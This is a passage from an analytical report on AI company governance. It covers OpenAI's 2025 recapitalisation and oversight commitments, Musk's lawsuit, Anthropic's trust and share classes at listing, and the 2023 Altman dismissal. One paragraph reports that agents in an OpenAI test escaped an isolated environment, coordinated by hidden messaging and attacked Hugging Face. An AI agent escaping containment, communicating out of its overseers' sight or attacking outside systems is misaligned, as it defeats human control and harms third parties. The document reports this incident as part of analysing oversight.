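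Shareholders may also want a faster release than is safe. Bostrom expects them to care about more than profit, because advanced AI would affect the rest of their lives too. That is plausible for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, but less so for harms that fall mainly on people who own no shares.

The plan also depends on the US government keeping a promise of its own. A government that can halt a company's work on safety grounds could use the same power to force it to hand over its technology, and would be more tempted to do so as the company became more important to national security. Bostrom's remedies include treaties, data centres in several countries and the shutdown keys described above. Rival states might still build their own systems, and he thinks foreign shareholding would reduce their urgency only slightly at present. In a note introducing a revised version of the paper,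 Bostrom wrote that he was proposing the model because a worked-out version would be useful for comparison with others, not out of great conviction.

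## Can founders rewrite the rules that bind them? OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders made several of the promises discussed so far, and the company later changed or dropped many of them. Two state attorneys general could have blocked the largest change, so OpenAI's history is also a test of whether an outside veto can stop founders from rewriting their own rules.

### The promises of 2015, 2018 and 2019

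OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave it $38 million in its early years. Donors to a nonprofit receive no shares, so Musk got only OpenAI's promise to use the money for its mission.

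In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI made this promise on its own authority, and publishing it gave no outsider an obvious right to enforce it.

The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, because a charity could not offer them a claim on profits. The nonprofit's board had to agree, and the investors had to accept a cap on their profits. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which also kept direct control of the subsidiary's management. OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, which invested in the subsidiary, had rights to OpenAI's other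 technology but not to AGI.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the business. About a year earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Under the new plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation. By January 2025, OpenAI was seeking a higher valuation from new investors, at which $30 billion would be 9%.

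The nonprofit's board had to approve the plan. OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to fight the plan in court. They had no vote, but their power to sue over charitable assets gave them leverage. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. California Attorney General Rob Bonta described an investigation and "extensive negotiations" lasting a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

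In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the profit caps but leave the nonprofit in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, likewise wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes as a result of the talks and was better for them.

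Pressure from the attorneys general may not have been the only reason OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control. In February 2025, before the reversal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who had opposed the change, cites this report. A nonprofit that alone can appoint a company's directors makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which suits the company's managers too. OpenAI might therefore have let the nonprofit keep this power even without pressure from regulators.

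### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant giving it the right to more shares if certain conditions are met. Investors' profits were no longer capped, and Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI.

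The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments. Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection, and the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office contains nearly the same list.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds it, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new classes of shares that can vote on directors.

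The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. New investment in March 2026 may have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22%, in which case 86% would be enough. Shareholders cannot choose a replacement, but directors may give more weight to shareholders' interests if they know shareholders can dismiss them.

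The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

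The committee's right of approval comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company. Their two boards, which have mostly the same members, could agree to amend it. They would have to give Bonta's office a copy of any material amendment, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but would not need his consent.

Other changes require at least 21 days' written notice to the attorney general. These include a change of control, a change to the company's mission and any amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the Foundation pays for any experts he hires to study it. Notice gives him time to go to court, but the change can go ahead if he does nothing. The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares, which would presumably count as a change of control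 and so require notice but not consent.

The memorandum itself is harder to escape. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it on behalf of the nonprofit, and no founder made a personal commitment.

California also obtained a benefit for itself that had little to do with AI safety. OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides there.

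### Two ways to read the settlement

Whether the public won or lost from the settlement depends on the point of comparison. Not For Private Gain compared the settlement with both the earlier structure and the December 2024 plan. The table shows the main differences.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
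| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | In the charter | Not mentioned | In the charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

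The nonprofit kept powers that OpenAI's December plan would have removed, and it received a larger stake, which looks like a success for the regulators. But OpenAI may have given up less than a comparison with that plan suggests, because a company that expects to negotiate has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

The nonprofit lost a good deal compared with the earlier structure. Its mission no longer comes first in decisions about matters such as lobbying, where commercial and public interests can also conflict. The nonprofit has no general right to govern AGI. The promise to help a rival remains among the company's published principles, but Not For Private Gain argues that it would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

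The financial exchange is harder to judge. Let V be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the total at which investors would have reached their caps. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received about 2% of the first C and everything above it. Ignoring the warrant and any dilution, it now receives 26% of V. The two are equal when

0.02C + (V − C) = 0.26V,

or when V is about 1.32 times C. Below that point the nonprofit is better off with its new stake. If V reaches three times C, the old claim would have paid 2.02C and the new one pays only 0.78C. The nonprofit has therefore gained if OpenAI does moderately well and lost if it becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the cap was for. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its caps, so outsiders cannot work out C.

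The warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit lost. It entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, which presumably include the warrant, at $26.8 billion. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the deadline will make the Foundation favour speed over caution when its committee reviews a release. The old claim on profits above the cap also rewarded commercial success, but did not depend on reaching a target price by a fixed date.

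Overlapping boards are a more immediate problem. By autumn 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also made up the company's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, the two independent directors need votes from four of the other nine to remove anyone from the company's board. Those four would be voting against a fellow director, or even themselves. In the earlier calculation, a second veto holder who always votes like the first adds no protection, and these two boards are close to that case.

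### Who can enforce a charitable promise

In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's rules on who can sue are slightly broader. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk's lawyers relied on section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code, which lets certain parties ask a court to stop or correct a breach of charitable trust. Those parties are the charity, its directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general, but not members of the public who simply think OpenAI has abandoned its mission.

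Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in federal court in 2024. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a commercial business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, likened the change to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had not been specific enough to create a charitable trust and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported.

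The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had assisted a breach also failed, because it depended on the claim of breach itself, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

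The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, but it does reveal a weakness in private enforcement. The American Bazaar reported that the jury had to decide whether the harm Musk alleged had occurred before a cutoff date that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. When a company changes in stages over a decade, a donor who waits to see where the changes lead may lose the right to challenge the early ones. Suing before a change is complete is also difficult. Earlier in the case, Musk asked the court to intervene on the ground that the attorneys general had not approved OpenAI's plans and might never do so. The court refused, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026).

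Attorneys general have more power than donors, but they have many other charities to supervise. The 2025 agreements make their job easier by giving them specific terms to check and regular meetings with OpenAI. Anyone can check whether the company has published a required report, which is much easier than proving in court that it has neglected humanity.

### The first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's record in September 2026, about ten months after the recapitalisation. It rated OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It judged three potentially breached, one partly met and three uncertain or not yet due. The high number of presumptions shows the limits of public scrutiny, since the public cannot read the contract that gives the safety committee its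 right of approval or learn what OpenAI tells the attorneys general.

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial. He said the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance from the company. This is more than many critics expected, but it is not a hard test of the committee's authority. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and managers can easily accept a short delay to a product that isn't urgent.

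In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed this kind of testing three days later.

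These were decisions about safety, so the mission should have come first. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that it did, although poor judgement alone could explain the same decisions. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded stricter testing, but only if it knew there was a problem. Its power to halt a release could not have prevented an attack by models that OpenAI had not yet released.

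*Not For Private Gain* found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements entitle the Foundation to free staff and resources from the company, and if the two disagree about how much it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. It would therefore be hard to blame a shortage of staff on the wording of the agreements.

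Soon after that review, on 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, about seven weeks before the agreements required it. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum. The critics also question the independence of the other directors. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July lead businesses that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's board must be independent, but the board itself decides which outside interests could compromise a director's judgement.

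Bonta became more forceful after the attack. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk, and Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

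The lawsuit shows that an attorney general who has made a deal with OpenAI is still willing to sue it. But states can bring claims of deception and public nuisance against companies that have no nonprofit parent. A court could punish OpenAI for the attack on those grounds without deciding whether the Foundation's directors supervised the company properly.

### Which rules moved

Like the presidents who tried to outlast their term limits, OpenAI used legal procedures rather than openly defying the rules it wanted to change. The people whose consent it needed agreed, and how well each rule survived depended largely on what they wanted.

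Few of those involved defended the profit cap. Investors were glad to see it go because it limited their returns. The nonprofit stood to gain from the cap, but its board agreed to give it up. The attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to receive fair value, which did not require keeping the cap, and a 26% stake in the company satisfied them. The public might have preferred the cap but had no vote. The same transaction ended the provision reserving AGI for the nonprofit, a change that directly benefited Microsoft.

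The nonprofit kept its mission and its right to appoint directors. The attorneys general insisted on both, but the takeover bid gave OpenAI's managers their own reason to want the appointment right, and the mission is broad enough to permit almost anything the company wants to do. Better evidence for the effect of an outside veto comes from terms with no obvious commercial benefit, such as the duty to ignore shareholders on questions of safety and the committee's place in the nonprofit. OpenAI's December plan contained neither, and it is hard to see why the company would have volunteered them. The veto probably made a difference there, although both concessions constrain OpenAI less because the boards overlap.

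The attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI was waiting for them to decide. Now that the transaction is complete, they have to notice a problem and persuade a court to act. OpenAI's next major change may be a stock market listing. Its finance chief has told employees that the listing will come in 2027 or sooner. If it requires a new class of shares with votes on directors, the Foundation will have to approve it, and nine of the eleven people deciding will also be directors of the company selling the shares.

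## Can founders and independent trustees share control? Anthropic before and after its stock listing

OpenAI's company and its nonprofit have almost the same directors. Anthropic tried to avoid that weakness by letting people outside its board choose most of the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now fill four of the board's seven seats. But when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders received a special share that carries a majority of the votes on most other matters. Neither the founders nor the trust can run the company alone, at least while the trust's seats are full.

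### The trust as announced in 2023

An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. The company revised the design over the next two years and published an outline in 2023. In it, Anthropic argued that AI could greatly help or harm people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it. Anthropic's directors could consider those people but answered only to stockholders. The trust was meant to be a stockholder with votes but no financial stake that would hold directors to the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

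Anthropic wanted the five trustees to think about extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business. For example, they could choose directors who would make managers test a new model for catastrophic risks even if a competitor might then reach the market first.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They included the head of the RAND Corporation, the leaders of three charities and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on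 the trustees' independence.

The trust's power was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised more money, until it could elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people in charge and that checks matter more once its decisions affect more of society. The pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust of certain major actions, for instance before transferring a sufficiently capable model. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, and trustees who dislike what they learn have to act through the directors they elected. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, nevertheless described the trust as able to block important decisions.

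Because the design was experimental, Anthropic included the "failsafe" that lets stockholders bypass the trustees. The company expected to use it rarely and to make most changes by agreement with the trustees. The required majority was to rise along with the trust's power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer adjustments as it learned how the arrangement worked.

### The trust reaches a majority

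In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That was within the promised four years, but it could perhaps have happened sooner. An earlier charter scheduled this final stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about charters obtained from Delaware, cited $13.7 billion raised by November 2024. Some of that money may not have counted under the charter's definition. Still, the eight months began only when the board made its determination, so the directors who were about to lose their majority had some influence over the date.

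The trust filled its fourth board seat in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the charter then in force. The trust had therefore held an actual majority for only a few weeks. For at least four months after Kreps resigned, the board was evenly split between three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not.

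The trust's membership was also changing. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee by late October. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The other two trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the only trustee remaining from 2023. One position was vacant.

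This turnover does not necessarily reflect a quarrel, since most trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. But half the trustees had served for less than five months when Anthropic filed to list its shares, and newcomers depend more on a company's managers to explain what is happening.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock.

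| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
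| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other questions put to stockholders. The percentages for Class F and Class T cannot be added or compared, because the two classes vote on different questions. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect the trust's four directors, and the trust has no vote on general matters.

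Classes F and T each consist of a single share. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' majority by issuing more stock. The public's shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The founders' company has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not a member.

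A majority of the founders who remain in the company decides how to cast the Class F vote. If all seven remain, four must agree. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, 60% of the Class F vote also counts in favour and the proposal passes. Public investors could therefore decide a matter, but only when the founders are deadlocked.

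The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave without ending the arrangement, and any two of the remaining three could then direct 50.1% of the general vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were among those three, they could direct it without the third founder's agreement.

After the share lapses, ordinary stockholders would elect the three directors outside the trust's control. To prepare for this, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to a Reuters report cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* On a seven-member board, an investor who won every election would then normally need two annual meetings to replace most directors, even if the trust no longer existed. The trust's own share does not expire.

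### Counting votes on the board

Suppose the founders' three directors all want to release a model and the trust's four are inclined to refuse. On a full board the trust's directors win by four votes to three, but if one of them changes sides, the founders' directors win instead. If each of the four is 90% likely to vote against release, and they decide independently, they win about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

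With one trust seat vacant, the result depends on what happens in a tie. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company has kept that rule, the three founder-elected directors, with Dario Amodei's casting vote, would outvote the trust's three. Without a casting vote, a tied motion would fail.

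A tied motion fails, so three trust directors can block a release if managers need the board's permission, but not if managers may release the model unless the board votes to stop them. The table again assumes that each trust director is 90% likely to hold firm and that the other three directors always support the founders.

| | Chance of refusing permission | Chance of ordering a halt |
|---|---|---|
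| Four trust directors | 66% | 66% |
| Three trust directors, ties fail | 73% | 0% |
| Three trust directors, chief executive breaks ties | 0% | 0% |

The second column may be closer to how Anthropic works. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. If managers can approve a release without the board, the trust's directors would need four votes to stop it. They would also need four votes to dismiss the chief executive. He presumably could not use a casting vote on his own dismissal, because of the conflict of interest, but a tie would still leave him in his job.

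An empty seat therefore removes most of the trust's power to act, though the trust may keep some of its power to refuse. The trustees can prevent this by filling the seat promptly, and their failure to replace Kreps for more than four months was a serious weakness, whatever the reason. They can also remove one of their own directors who sides with the founders, but they may not learn of the disagreement until after the vote, when the model is already on sale.

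Another rule could weaken the majority. Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or directors allied with them, they could keep the seat empty by rejecting every candidate, leaving the board split three to three. An independent approver would help the founders less, but the requirement would still make the seat slower to fill.

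The founders also hear about prospective trustees in advance. The trustees choose new colleagues by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. The notice gives her time to object privately to a candidate, though not the power to reject one. By contrast, the board's safety and risk committee in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

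### Changing the trust without the trustees

A founder who lost a board vote might try to change the trust, but the charter that loops examined offered little way to do so. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes of stock consented. The charter had no provision for stockholders to overrule the trust, so loops concluded that the failsafe announced in 2023 must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret.

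Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement on 26 October as exhibits to its registration statement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That reading is consistent with Class E, which gives employees votes on specified protections. If it is correct, people inside the company can still use the failsafe after the listing, despite the trust's majority on the board.

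However, "overrule" could mean several things. In a dispute about a model, replacing the trustees would be slower than reversing a board decision, but its effects would last longer. Ending the trust would go further, and Anthropic has considered that possibility. According to KSL's account, the company's rules would still require directors to follow provisions about its public benefit purpose if the trust's share disappeared or passed to someone who did not share its mission. The directors would keep a broad duty, but no independent body would choose most of them.

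How easily the founders could use the failsafe depends on the majority it requires and whose votes count. Suppose it requires a fraction M of the general vote, including Class F. The founders start with 0.501, so the fraction of Class A votes they need is

(M − 0.501)/0.499.

The founders need about 33% of Class A votes if M is two thirds, and about 70% if M is 85%. They already have some of those votes because they also own Class A shares. But if Class A must approve the change separately, or Class F does not count, the special share does not help them reach the required majority.

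The same calculation also applies when investors want to end the trust. If Class F counts and the required majority is above 49.9%, all the other holders of Class A shares together cannot end the trust unless the founders join them. The trust is then safe from investors for as long as the founders want to keep it.

Requiring employees' consent would restrain the founders more than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. A vote would let employees resist easily, without first guessing how many colleagues would join them. But employees who also own ordinary shares may gain from an early release. They are also likely to hear the founders' side of a dispute first, and the founders can influence their careers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the Class E stock. A critic who moves to another AI company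 can therefore no longer vote.

The Voting Agreement mentioned in the earlier charter may be just as important. It included the trust, and loops thought it might require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Rijo's description of the 33 exhibits mentions the trust and founders' agreements, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but no voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced it. If the old agreement still applies but is unpublished, the public knows that the trust elects four directors but not whether the trustees are free to choose them.

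The commercial contracts among the exhibits also have many gaps, because Anthropic removed prices, revenue targets and other details it considers confidential. The trust does not have to make public filings of its own. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trustees. Minutes of the trustees' meetings, or a list of their disagreements with managers, would reveal far more about their independence.

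### Who gained power in the listing

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve giving them such votes. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale.

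The trust still elects four directors after the listing, as it did under the old charter. The founders gained control of a seat that had belonged to investors. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat elected by its newer investors to give them direct representation "into the future". The old charter gave one seat to the holders of preferred stock and two to common stockholders, who had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The general vote, which the founders control, now decides all three.

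One explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from investors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported this as the purpose of the new votes, and Anthropic's filing described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A listed company with a highly competitive product can expect shareholders to press for faster releases. At Anthropic, neither those shareholders nor a hostile buyer could elect a director, approve a merger or change the charter against the founders' wishes.

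The listing did make it easier for investors to sue over the public benefit duty. It lowered the stake stockholders need from 2% of the company to $2 million of shares, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Suppliers also have influence over Anthropic, through their contracts. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and four other companies took part in the private sale, and most of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing power. Their new shares have no general vote, but their contracts set conditions for providing money and equipment. Google, for example, can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If the trust's directors delayed an important model and sales fell, Anthropic could find it harder to pay for computers it had already ordered. Its commitments come to roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner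 cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Mowshowitz put the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion, so money alone would not have forced it to release a model in its first year on the stock market.

Supporters of the trust can fairly say that Anthropic has transferred real power to outsiders. The trustees do not sit on the company's board and have no financial interest in its success. Four directors they elected could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could not use their 50.1% of the general vote to choose those directors' replacements. The founders might have tried to weaken the trust when they rewrote the charter for the listing, but the trust kept its majority. That is some evidence of sincerity, although abolishing a well-known safety measure just before asking the public for money would have been embarrassing.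 The trust may also become more powerful once most of the founders have gone, because no other group will have as much say over the board.

The trust may not use its power as people worried about AI would like. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees serving in October had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could ask experts for advice, but they would need considerable confidence to overrule a founder who had worked on AI for years and told them a model was safe.

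Critics can point out that the founders need to own very little of the company to keep their voting majority. Each has about 240 million shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% but leave them with 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. Like an asset lock, the pledges reduce what the founders could gain financially from a hasty release, but they don't make the founders give up control.

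The special share also changes what a founder can do after losing an argument with the trust. Before the listing, she would have needed other stockholders' support for any change that required their votes. Now the founders can pass an ordinary resolution by themselves. If Mowshowitz is right, they can also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Investors have almost no say in that dispute, so the trust would have to rely on its own directors, the staff or public opinion to resist.

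## Does outside authority hold when it is used against management?

Anthropic's trust has not yet had to publicly use the directors it appoints against the founders. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed a founder in November 2023, but he was back in charge within five days. The Danish foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk had more success in 2025, when it replaced most of the company's board.

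### Five days at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the business, had six members. Three worked at the company. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who held no shares. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Investors had no say in who sat on the board.

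Sutskever had long wanted Altman to go. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. He did not think removing Altman was feasible until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. He then sent the three outsiders a 52-page memo that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

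On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day, minutes after Altman learned of the decision, OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Brockman, who lost his position as chairman, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

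By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of shares, including employees', at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. The directors discussed taking Altman back. They also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run both companies, but the merger talks soon ended.

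On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati now wanted to rehire Altman, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other executives had reportedly turned the job down. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

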